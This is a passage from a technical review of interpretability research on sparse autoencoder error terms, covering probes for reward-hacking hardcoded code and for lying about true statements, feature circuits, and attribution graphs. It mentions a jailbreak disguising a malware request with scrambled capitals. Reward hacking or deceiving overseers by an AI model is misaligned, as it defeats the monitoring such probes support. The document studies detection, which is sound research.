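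The result matters for privacy methods that act on latents. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) identifies latents linked to personal information and suppresses them, which reduced the leakage of email addresses from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned on the Enron emails. Adding the error term back after such an edit protects the model's performance but also restores any membership evidence the term holds. Passing on only the reconstruction removes this evidence along with everything else in the error term, which usually makes the model's predictions worse. An attacker needs access to the activations to read the error term directly. Someone who sees only the model's output can exploit the evidence only if later layers carry it to the output.

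### A code probe that gets 74% of its score from the error term

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report the other test in an appendix to *Decodability is Not Causality*, a paper about a different probe. They applied a linear probe that another team had released for layer 20 of Qwen3-8B to solutions to short Python problems. Some solutions were correct, and others were hardcoded to return the expected answers to the visible tests but would fail hidden ones. Hardcoding is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. The paper describes the probe as trained on such code, but the probe's file name mentions "diverse deception", so its training data may have been broader.

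Before studying which latents the probe relies on, Tiwari and colleagues checked how much of its score the reconstruction preserved. With the probe's weights fixed, the reconstruction contributed 1.00 of the 3.84 score (26%) and the error term contributed 2.84 (74%).

The next experiment used a learned mask to choose which latents to remove. The mask multiplies each latent's contribution to the score by a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights so that the total matches the probe's score, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. Removing the top 50 latents flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% of its predictions on activations. Larger masks flipped at most 4.5% of the predictions on activations. Choosing latents by how well their directions align with the probe gave similar results, flipping about a third of predictions on reconstructions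 and almost none on activations.

The flip rates are not independent evidence, because removing a set of latents lowers both scores by the same amount. Suppose the cut-off is zero and an example has the average scores. If the removed latents contribute 1.5, the score on the reconstruction falls from 1.00 to −0.50 and the prediction flips, while the score on the activation falls from 3.84 to 2.34 and the prediction stays the same. A large contribution from the error term is enough to make the flip rates differ.

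### Three ways to get 74% without losing the label

The split doesn't show that the reconstruction has lost information about hardcoding. One problem is that the paper does not say how it averaged the score. Suppose 3.84 is the average over all examples, correct and hardcoded together. The error term might then add 2.84 to every score, which would give it 74% of the average but no ability to separate the classes. The gap between the two classes' average scores avoids this problem, because a constant cancels out:

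share in the error term = w·(ē₊ − ē₋) / w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋)

Here ē₊ and x̄₊ are the average error term and average activation for the hardcoded solutions, and ē₋ and x̄₋ are the averages for the correct ones.

The error term could account for 74% of the class gap without changing the probe's AUROC. This would happen if the SAE only shrank the activations' component along the probe's direction to 26% of its original size. The probe's predictions might still flip, because the original threshold would no longer suit the smaller scores.

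The label may also exist in a second copy that this probe mostly ignores. In the earlier example where both coordinates carry the label, an honest text gives (3, 0.4) and the SAE keeps only the first coordinate. Three probes all separate the classes perfectly on the activations:

| Probe weights | Score of an honest text | Part from the reconstruction | Part from the error term | Share in the error term |
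|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| (1, 22.5) | 12 | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |

The activations, the SAE and the label are the same in every row, so the share depends on the probe. It therefore can't measure how much information about a concept the SAE has lost.

Two further measurements would distinguish these cases. The unchanged probe's AUROC on reconstructions would stay high if the error term only added a constant or if the reconstruction only weakened the signal. A new probe trained on reconstructions would find a second copy of the signal. The detectors in *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* were trained this way, so that paper bears more directly on lost information, even without effect sizes.

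The share is still worth calculating, since it needs only a few averages and no further training. Tiwari and colleagues treat their result as a boundary case and conclude that researchers should verify that the SAE represents a probe's signal before interpreting interventions on latents. The Qwen test supports this well, because anyone who had tested the selected latents only on reconstructions would have thought they explained much of the probe's behaviour, when removing them hardly affected the probe's real predictions. But the test covers one probe at one layer with one SAE, so it can't show how common such cases are or whether probes for reward hacking are especially prone to them.

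A low share is only partial evidence that the error term can be dropped safely. The share measures the gap between the classes' average scores, but AUROC also depends on how much scores vary within each class. The error term could contribute little to the gap but cancel much of the noise in the reconstruction's part of the score, and dropping it would then lower the AUROC considerably.

### The truth probe on Gemma

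The main experiment in the same paper seems to have had the opposite outcome. It gave Gemma 2 9B IT factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe was a direction fitted by regression to whether each statement was true, with a separate term for negation. It distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, despite the instruction to answer incorrectly.

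Tiwari and colleagues removed this direction from the activations at layer 20, which changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. They then removed 16 of the SAE's 16,384 latents instead, choosing ones that ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for how much small changes in their strength affected the model's answer. This changed 12.1% of answers. Removing the 16 latents most aligned with the probe changed 6.8%, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.7%. Removing 16 latents chosen by a learned mask changed 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

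The changes did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, changing the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents evidently push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

The contrast with Qwen is weaker than it first appears, because the two experiments count different things.

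| | Code probe | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model under study | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | Gemma 2 9B IT |
| Model used to train the SAE | Qwen3-8B base | Gemma 2 9B IT |
| Latents removed | 50 | 16 |
| What can flip | The probe's prediction | The model's answer |
| Flips after removing latents | 32.7% on reconstructions, 2.1% on activations | 12.1% |
| Flips after removing the whole direction | Not reported | 18.1% |
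| Share of the probe's score in the error term | 74% | Not reported |

For Gemma, Tiwari and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. These measures of overall quality don't show how well the SAE preserves the truth direction in particular. Neither does the two-thirds figure, because removing a latent also removes the parts of its direction that are unrelated to the probe, and these may affect the answer too. The Gemma experiment shows that a few latents can change the model's answers substantially, but the truth probe could still get a sizeable share of its score from the error term.

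### The SAE, the concept or the probe

If the difference is real, the SAE is an obvious possible cause. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained its SAEs for Qwen3-8B on the base model, with text from the company's pretraining data, but the probe reads the post-trained model. Tiwari and colleagues call the Qwen-Scope SAE they used "matching", which is true of the layer. Gemma had no such mismatch, since Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model.

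The mismatch may not matter much, since Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues note in *Feature Drift* that earlier work found base-model SAEs to transfer well to chat models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) relies on such findings to use base-model SAEs on Gemma 2 9B IT. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied an SAE from Qwen-Scope to the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. One latent was enough to make the model start a refusal on all 30 tested questions that it had answered wrongly, but Kazei found no single latent for confident wrong answers. Even if SAEs transfer well on average, they may not preserve a direction that became important only during post-training.

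General reconstruction quality probably can't explain a share as high as 74%. Delisle and Tan tested both collections on Wikipedia text, using the base models. With abnormally large activations excluded, the SAEs left 28% to 33% of the variance unexplained at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents left 18% to 25% unexplained at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. Outside the direction with the most variance, the ranges were nearly the same, at 28% to 34% for Qwen and 28% to 39% for Gemma. If the error term contained a similar share of every direction, it would account for about a third of a Qwen probe's score.

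The abnormally large activations are a special problem for Qwen because the Qwen team left them out of SAE training. When Delisle and Tan put them back into the test data, the error outside the dominant direction was 16 to 21 times the variance there. A probe reading a token with such an activation could find almost any split of the signal between the reconstruction and the error. But these activations occur mostly at the first token of a text, and the code probe reads the last token, so they are unlikely to explain its result.

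The kind of text may matter more. Solutions hardcoded to pass visible tests are presumably rare in pretraining data, while simple statements about cities or inventors are common. An SAE trained on more of the relevant text might represent hardcoding better, as medical SAEs did for medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. But for harmful intent, Smith and colleagues recovered less than a fifth of the loss by fine-tuning their SAE on chat data. Hardcoding could also be harder to capture in a few latents, because code is hardcoded only in relation to its tests and this need not be apparent from any single word or line.

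The two probes also differ in kind, since the truth direction came from a regression with no settings to tune and the other probe was a trained classifier. A trained classifier can rely heavily on directions with little variance if they separate its training examples well, and reproducing such directions does little to lower an SAE's training loss. When Tiwari and colleagues tried logistic regression on the truth data, the resulting probes were unstable. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty on large weights, but the latents most aligned with the probe changed. The top 30 latents with no penalty and with the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 (the number in both lists divided by the number in either). Probes that differ this much could easily get different shares of their scores from the error term, even with the same SAE and labels.

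Qwen3-1.7B would be convenient for separating these explanations because SAEs exist for both its base and post-trained versions. Qwen-Scope covers the base version, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of the post-trained version. The latter paper's SAEs for Qwen3-8B stop at layer 8, which is too early for the code probe. A researcher could train several kinds of probe for hardcoding and for truth on the post-trained 1.7B model, then use both SAEs to split each probe's class gap between the reconstruction and the error term. If the error term's share were much smaller with the SAE trained on the post-trained model, the mismatch would be the likely cause, although the two collections also differ in training text and SAE design. If the share varied more between probes for the same concept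 than between SAEs, the 74% would reflect the code probe more than the dictionary.

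## Whether the model uses the error term: a subject-verb agreement circuit

Even a perfect probe score on the error term would not show that the model uses the information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from a recurrent model that solves mazes. This model keeps two internal states, z_H and z_L, and probes can decode properties of the whole path from either. But replacing z_L with its value from another run changes the model's intermediate path more than replacing z_H does.

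To patch an error term, researchers run the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, copy the error term from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. This tests whether the difference between the two error terms matters to the output. To ablate an error term, they replace it with a value that doesn't depend on the sentence, such as zero or an average over many sentences, and test whether the model can do without it.

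### Error nodes and the faithfulness score

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used both methods to study how models choose between singular and plural verbs. A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the SAE latents and error terms that most affect one behaviour. Each latent at each token position is a node, and each error term is an error node. Because the full graph includes the error nodes, it reproduces the model exactly. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

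They ranked the nodes by indirect effect:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with node a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

Here m measures the model's preference, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If m is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −2 when one node takes the value it has on "The teachers", that node's indirect effect is 1. Running the model again for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold.

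A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit achieves by itself:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model. To calculate m(C), the researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average over the dataset. To calculate m(∅), they set every node to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it performs no better than the model with every node set to its average.

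About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. These counts make the SAEs look better than they are, because each error node is a whole vector but counts as one node. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model", while removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which uses a different method to estimate the nodes' effects, found the same pattern in Pythia with the same SAEs.

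The difference between the two kinds of error node fits the view of Lieberum and colleagues that the residual stream is a bottleneck.

However, the error terms alone aren't enough for the model to do the task. When Marks and colleagues ablated a few of the circuit's nodes but left every error term in place, they eliminated the model's performance.

### The girls that the assistants hate

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues examined the error nodes in one of these circuits more closely in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, the report that contains Hua's probes. In their task, Gemma 2 2B reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to predict a verb that agrees with "girls", such as "go". If the subject is "girl", the right verb is "goes", even though the nearer noun, "assistants", is plural.

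Gemma Scope's SAEs often leave large error terms in this model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the fraction of variance the SAEs left unexplained on its own task prompts, using the SAE with L0 closest to 100 at each layer. The fraction ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

According to the circuit that Marks and colleagues published for Gemma, attention moves the subject's number to the last token ("hate") at about layer 16, and a latent for a plural subject is active at that token at layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues noticed that the most influential error nodes were at the last token and that many were connected to one another across successive layers. They hypothesised that these nodes held intermediate steps in computing the plural-subject latent.

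An error node can have an indirect effect only if its value differs between the "girl" and "girls" sentences. Any effect at the last token in a layer before 16 would therefore mean that some information about the subject had reached that token earlier than the latents indicate. The team estimated the effects from gradients, and for residual-stream error nodes these estimates correlated almost perfectly with the effects measured by actual patching.

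### Unstable faithfulness scores

Kutsyk and colleagues first had to deal with some extreme faithfulness scores. They calculated a ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, whereas Marks and colleagues define faithfulness with values of m averaged over all inputs. A single prompt's ratio can become extreme when the model barely prefers either verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, if m(∅) is 0.3, m(M) is 0.5 and m(C) is 1.5, faithfulness is 1.2/0.2, or 6.

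They kept only prompts on which m(M) was above 4, meaning Gemma gave the correct verb at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

All the later experiments used the filtered prompts, so their results cover only the third of the dataset on which Gemma was most confident. The error terms might play a different role when the model is less confident.

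### Removing the error nodes and restoring latents

In the main experiment, Kutsyk and colleagues set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their averages in every layer except the last two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored the most important latents in a chosen range of layers to their values from an undisturbed run. If the error nodes mattered only for computing the plural-subject latent, restoring that one latent should have returned faithfulness to 1.

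Restoring just one latent was not enough, but restoring the top 25 in each layer around layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 made little difference. Removing the error nodes thus seems to do most of its damage by preventing the model from computing a few dozen later latents correctly. Someone could still find the subject's number by reading the latents at layer 18 in an ordinary run, but might not be able to trace how the model computed it.

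The team decided beforehand that a failed restoration would refute the hypothesis but a successful one would not confirm it, because the error nodes might also affect the answer by a route that bypasses the restored latents. Also, latents that track a plural subject nearly give the answer, so correcting them would probably help regardless of what caused the damage. The restoration shows where the damage appears, but not what the error terms contained.

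### Layers 11 to 18, and two kinds of ablation

Ablating the error nodes in only a few adjacent layers did much less harm. In layers before 10, faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Ablating them in eight adjacent layers had a larger effect, and the most damaging window was layers 11 to 18, where faithfulness fell to about 0.3. Extending the ablation upwards from layer 0 reduced performance gradually, apart from a sharp drop at layer 18.

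Other parts of a model often compensate for an ablated component, so error nodes can matter even when ablating a short window of them has a small effect. Removing eight layers of error nodes did more harm than removing sets of latents from the same layers with a larger total estimated effect. However, the results were noisy, and the researchers didn't consider them strong evidence that error nodes and latents differ in kind.

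Zero ablation of the error nodes did more harm than mean ablation, and the gap was larger than for latents. Mean ablation replaces an error term with its average over the dataset, which removes only what varies between prompts, including any difference between "girl" and "girls". Zero ablation also removes the average, which contains whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the presence of a relative clause. Kutsyk and colleagues took the larger gap as rough evidence that the error terms hold more information about the task in general.

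The average part could also matter without holding any such information, if later layers depend on a constant being there. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes this point about components that have the same nonzero value on every input. Setting one to zero can ruin a circuit's score, even though replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree about which component causes an effect. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, setting an attention head in Gemma 2 2B to zero cut the strength of a latent by 57%, but setting the head to its average raised the latent's strength by 7%. In Kutsyk and colleagues' restoration experiment, zero ablation gave better results than mean ablation, and restoring the top 100 latents in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0. They found this counter-intuitive,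 since zero should be the more abnormal input.

### Built up gradually, missing or redundant

Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions. The team hypothesized a variant called cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build up a feature together. Anthropic researchers had suggested that a model might naturally do this if it has more layers than a computation needs. The input to an early layer's SAE would then contain only an unfinished version of the feature.

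Suppose four successive layers each add 0.25 of a feature's direction to the residual stream, and every layer's SAE has a latent for that direction with a threshold of 0.6. After two layers the feature's strength is 0.5, so the latent is inactive and the whole feature is in the error term. After three layers the strength is 0.75, and the latent becomes active. The error term would therefore contain the feature at the early layers even though every SAE has a latent for its direction.

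Kutsyk and colleagues wanted to test this with crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several layers at once. Anthropic had found that many crosscoder latents have substantial strength across most layers, but noted that one layer could produce a feature and the next could merely amplify it. Kutsyk and colleagues didn't run the test because too many latents in their own crosscoders never activated.

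A simpler explanation is that the dictionaries lack some features that the model uses on the way to the plural-subject latent. The team found this hard to believe, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features in a very common grammatical task. But these failures would hardly be independent, since the SAEs had the same kind of training and neighbouring layers of the residual stream have similar activations. Engels and colleagues also found that SAEs of different sizes tend to fail in the same contexts.

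The researchers leaned towards redundant features as the explanation. A model might develop a crude mechanism early in training and a better one later, and the old one might remain because it does no harm. The error terms could then contain the older version. The researchers acknowledge that the large effect of ablation counts against this, since removing a redundant mechanism should do little damage while the main one still works.

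### Does the error term only keep the activation normal?

A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* suggested that the later layers might fail just because a reconstruction differs from any activation they received in training, which would not require the error to contain hidden features. The commenter proposed separating the linear part of the error from the nonlinear part and restoring each by itself. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error term would probably just be correcting distortions that the SAE had introduced. If the linear part mattered, it might contain features that an SAE doesn't benefit from learning because they are too weak and need too many latents.

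Kutsyk replied that abnormal inputs were a plausible cause of the ablation results but didn't easily explain the patching results. Copying the error term from a sentence with the other kind of subject made the model favour the other verb. If the error term only kept activations in their usual range, one sentence's error term should have worked about as well as another's. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, though both effects could be present. Nobody in the exchange had run the proposed test.

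The patching result shows that the error term varies with the subject in a way that affects the answer, but not that the dictionary lacks the relevant feature. If the SAE reproduces the plural-subject direction too weakly, patching the error term still pushes the model towards the other verb. One could test for this by removing from the error term everything that lies along the directions of active latents and patching only the remainder. If the answer still shifted, weak reproduction of those latents would not explain the shift.

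### Error terms that cancel jumps in the reconstruction

Some of the error term's influence can come from the way an SAE switches latents on and off, as Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and one latent for each axis makes the effect easy to see. The activation (1, 0.95) activates the latent for the first axis, so the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error term is (0, 0.95). A slight change to (0.95, 1) activates the other latent instead:

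| | Before | After | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 0.95) | (0.95, 1) | 0.07 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Error term | (0, 0.95) | (0.95, 0) | 1.34 |

The activation hardly moves, but the reconstruction jumps, and the error term has to jump in the opposite direction to compensate.

Li removed single latents at one layer of small Pythia models and measured the change at the next layer. With the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, removing a latent changed which latents were active at layer 4 in 84% of cases. Across five pairs of TopK SAEs, the latents that switched on or off typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times the whole change in the activation, and the change in the error term cancelled the excess.

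Surprisingly, this meant that for subject-verb agreement, more accurate predictions of the next layer's latents led to worse predictions of the model's output. Li compared two methods of predicting those latents after a removal. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same latents stay active, and its typical error was 0.739 of the true change. Li's method recalculates which latents are active, and its typical error was 0.121. Li then put the predicted latents into the model while holding the error term at its old value. The average error in the score difference between the two verbs was 0.285 with Li's method, 0.146 with the standard method, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

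Ablating error terms also removes this compensation, so some of the drop to 0.13 in Gemma may come from uncancelled jumps rather than lost information, though it is hard to know how much. The latents of Gemma Scope's SAEs also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li tested only TopK SAEs and one pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise smoothly from zero. In the ReLU pair, latents switching on or off produced a change only 0.045 times as large as the change in the activation.

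But cancellation doesn't explain the patching result well. If the error term mainly offset an exaggerated difference between the two reconstructions, patching it alone should tend to push the model away from the other verb, not towards it. Only one error node in Gemma's circuit, at layer 24, had that effect. Kutsyk and colleagues thought the error nodes in the last two layers might have a different role from the rest, and that role could be cancellation.

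### How much influence error nodes have in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes error nodes in its attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at a particular output on a single prompt. Anthropic uses this method on its own models. The graph's latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An error node is the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Error nodes in these graphs affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace their contribution further back.

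These errors are fairly large. The best transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers left out the error nodes and replaced all of the research model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident.

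Two scores measure the error nodes' influence within a graph, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or input tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's importance to the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output that pass only through latents.

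| Dictionary | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | One example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer (Ameisen and colleagues) | The same example | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In this example, error nodes supply about a fifth of the weighted inputs, but paths that start at an error node account for 39% of the influence on the output. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because an error node can enter at each step along a path. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If every step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured scores. Cross-layer transcoders may therefore reduce the influence of error nodes mostly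 by shortening the paths, not by predicting better at each step.

Averages can also hide prompts that the graph barely explains. Ameisen and colleagues describe a jailbreak that disguises a request for malware with scrambled capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and refusal-related latents were active at the start of its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that such text is unlike the transcoder's usual inputs, which makes large errors likely.

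Scores from 2026 are higher, but may not be comparable with earlier ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are small models, and the example graph in the paper shows how GPT-2 completes the easy prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. One explanation it offers is that longer conversations spread the computation over more latents.

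Better SAEs should reduce the role of error nodes. In the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues observed that a smaller share of the total effect went through error nodes when the SAEs were better, and they proposed this share as a measure of SAE quality.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids error nodes by building circuits from the model's own MLP neurons. On the same agreement benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, far fewer than earlier neuron circuits had needed. The reduction came from measuring the neurons inside each MLP block instead of the block's output, and from estimating effects with the method from *RelP*.

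The human raters in *Sparse Feature Circuits* found neurons much harder to interpret than latents, but neurons could still help to identify what the error terms contain. Arora and colleagues also report results for Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher could trace which of its neurons write to the error terms in layers 11 to 18 and which later neurons read from them.

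## Why training for sparse reconstruction drops information that a probe needs

An SAE's training loss penalizes squared error and the number of active latents, but doesn't use labels. When the SAE can't reproduce an activation exactly, training tends to leave out the parts that add least to the squared error. These parts remain in the error term, and a probe may need them. The risk depends on how the model stores the information, which may be weak, spread over many dimensions, arranged along a curve or mixed with a few very large values. Researchers have proposed changes to SAEs for most of these cases, with mixed results.

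### Equal error and sparsity, different readouts

Suppose there are four activations, (±1, ±1), and the sign of each coordinate is a separate label. An SAE that keeps only the first coordinate and one that keeps only the second both use one active latent per activation and have a squared error of 1, but each loses the label that the other preserves.

Deshpande proves a related result for ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts a number. The probe minimises the sum of its squared errors over n activations plus nλ times the squared length of its weight vector. The proof uses two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes (1, 0) to (1.5, 0) and leaves (0, 1) as it is. The other changes only (0, 1), to (0, 1.5). Each reconstruction has a total squared error of 0.25 and uses one active latent per activation.

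Suppose the probe's target is 1 for the activation (1, 0) and 0 for the other activation. With λ = 0.5, a probe fitted to the activations predicts 0.5 for (1, 0), because the penalty shrinks its weights. A probe refitted to the reconstruction that stretches this activation predicts 0.69, a squared change of 0.037. The other reconstruction doesn't change this prediction. Swapping the targets swaps the two reconstructions' results, so neither is better for every task.

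Deshpande's construction loses no label information, since the probe still ranks the two activations correctly. It proves only that reconstruction error and sparsity don't determine the probe's readout. The four-point example shows how much readouts can differ.

### The cost of leaving a direction out

Let s = σ² be the sum of the squared values that n activations take along some direction. Omitting that direction from the reconstruction adds s to the total squared error.

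For a probe, the cost depends on how well it could have read the direction. Write the n values as σu, where u is a pattern of length 1, and suppose the target is u itself. A ridge probe with weight w on this direction minimises

(1 − wσ)² + nλw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = σ/(s + nλ), so the probe predicts s/(s + nλ) times the target. Without the direction it predicts 0. The squared change in its predictions is therefore

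readout cost = (s / (s + nλ))²

With nλ = 0.5, the two costs compare as follows:

| Strength s | Cost in squared error | Readout cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The readout loss from omitting a direction never exceeds 1, because extra strength hardly helps once a direction is easy to read. Squared error has no such limit. Omitting the direction with s = 4 adds four times as much squared error as omitting the one with s = 1, but only 1.78 times as much readout loss.

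Both costs still rise with s. Deshpande proves that if an approximation can keep only a fixed number of directions and all targets count equally, minimizing either cost means keeping the strongest directions. Switching to the readout cost would therefore not preserve a weak direction that carries a safety label, but giving that label more weight could. In the example, the direction with s = 1 replaces the one with s = 4 only if its task weight is more than 1.78 times as large.

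This calculation assumes that the targets line up with the main directions of the activations, and it limits the number of directions rather than the number of active latents per token. It still helps explain why rare signals are easily lost. Since s is a sum over activations, a direction with a strength of 2 on one token in a thousand adds about as much to s as a direction with a strength of about 0.06 on every token.

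### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

Deshpande's remedy adds a second term to the training loss. For each batch, it fits ridge probes for random targets to the activations and to the reconstructions, then penalises the differences between their predictions. This needs no labels. The squared error stays in the loss to keep the reconstruction in the coordinates that the language model uses.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each SAE with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token. On held-out activations, the new loss reduced readout distortion, the squared change in the probes' predictions, by 10.6% to 11.4%. Reconstruction error was also very slightly lower. In each pair, 67% to 69% of random targets did clearly better with the new loss, and 9% to 10% did clearly worse.

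The new loss didn't improve probes for real concepts. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, the AUROC of probes on five latents was about 0.004 lower with the new loss, on average over 113 tasks grouped into 60 families. Probes on whole reconstructions, a more relevant test of lost information, scored about the same with either loss. Perhaps random targets are a poor substitute for real concepts, or the ordinary SAE had lost too little information on these tasks for the new loss to help. The Pythia SAEs were also trained on only a quarter as much data as the GPT-2 ones.

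The new loss can also make the model itself perform worse. In one test, with the reconstructions inserted, GPT-2 chose which of two names completes a sentence. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the readout-preserving SAEs than with the ordinary ones.

Specifying the important tasks in advance worked better, at least on artificial data. Deshpande placed weak features in a subspace and gave targets from this subspace extra weight during training. Median distortion on new targets from the same subspace fell by 25%, with no increase in reconstruction error. The gain barely changed when Deshpande varied the weight by a factor of 16, so a sharp threshold like 1.78 doesn't carry over to sparse codes. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests could specify that task in the same way, but the method can't target behaviours that nobody has identified yet.

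### A fixed cue survives while varied behaviour disappears

A behaviour such as reasoning or deception can take many forms, and a few stock phrases may accompany most of them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove that a sparse code can keep the phrases and lose most of the rest. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

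h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is Gaussian noise spread evenly over k − 1 other dimensions, with an average squared length of 1.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains v₁ and an exact set of perpendicular directions for g. Without a sparsity penalty, the code would reproduce h perfectly, so any loss comes from sparsity rather than from missing directions.

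With a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, the best code treats each coordinate separately. It moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2, provided a is large enough. For the varied part, Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length in the code is at most

b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

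and φ is the standard normal density. For a numerical case, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cue and the varied part start with equal average squared length. The code then keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length, however many dimensions g has. The varied part does much worse:

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical size of one coordinate | Upper bound on the share kept | Share kept, calculated exactly |
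|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

Spreading the same total over more dimensions makes each coordinate smaller, until almost none exceeds the cut-off of 0.2.

A companion theorem covers TopK codes, which keep the K largest coordinates. The share of the varied part that survives is on average at most

K/(k − 1) · (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)

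With K = 10 and 1,000 dimensions, this is about 17%. A cue with only 4% of the varied part's squared length would still almost always be among the ten largest coordinates.

These theorems are about squared length, not label information, but we can use the same model to estimate what a probe would lose. Suppose the label is whether the 100 coordinates of g in the second row of the table have a positive sum. An activation probe can separate the classes perfectly. In the reconstruction, fewer than 5 of the 100 coordinates are typically nonzero, and their sum correlates with the true sum at only about 0.42, so a reconstruction probe would have an AUROC of roughly 0.7.

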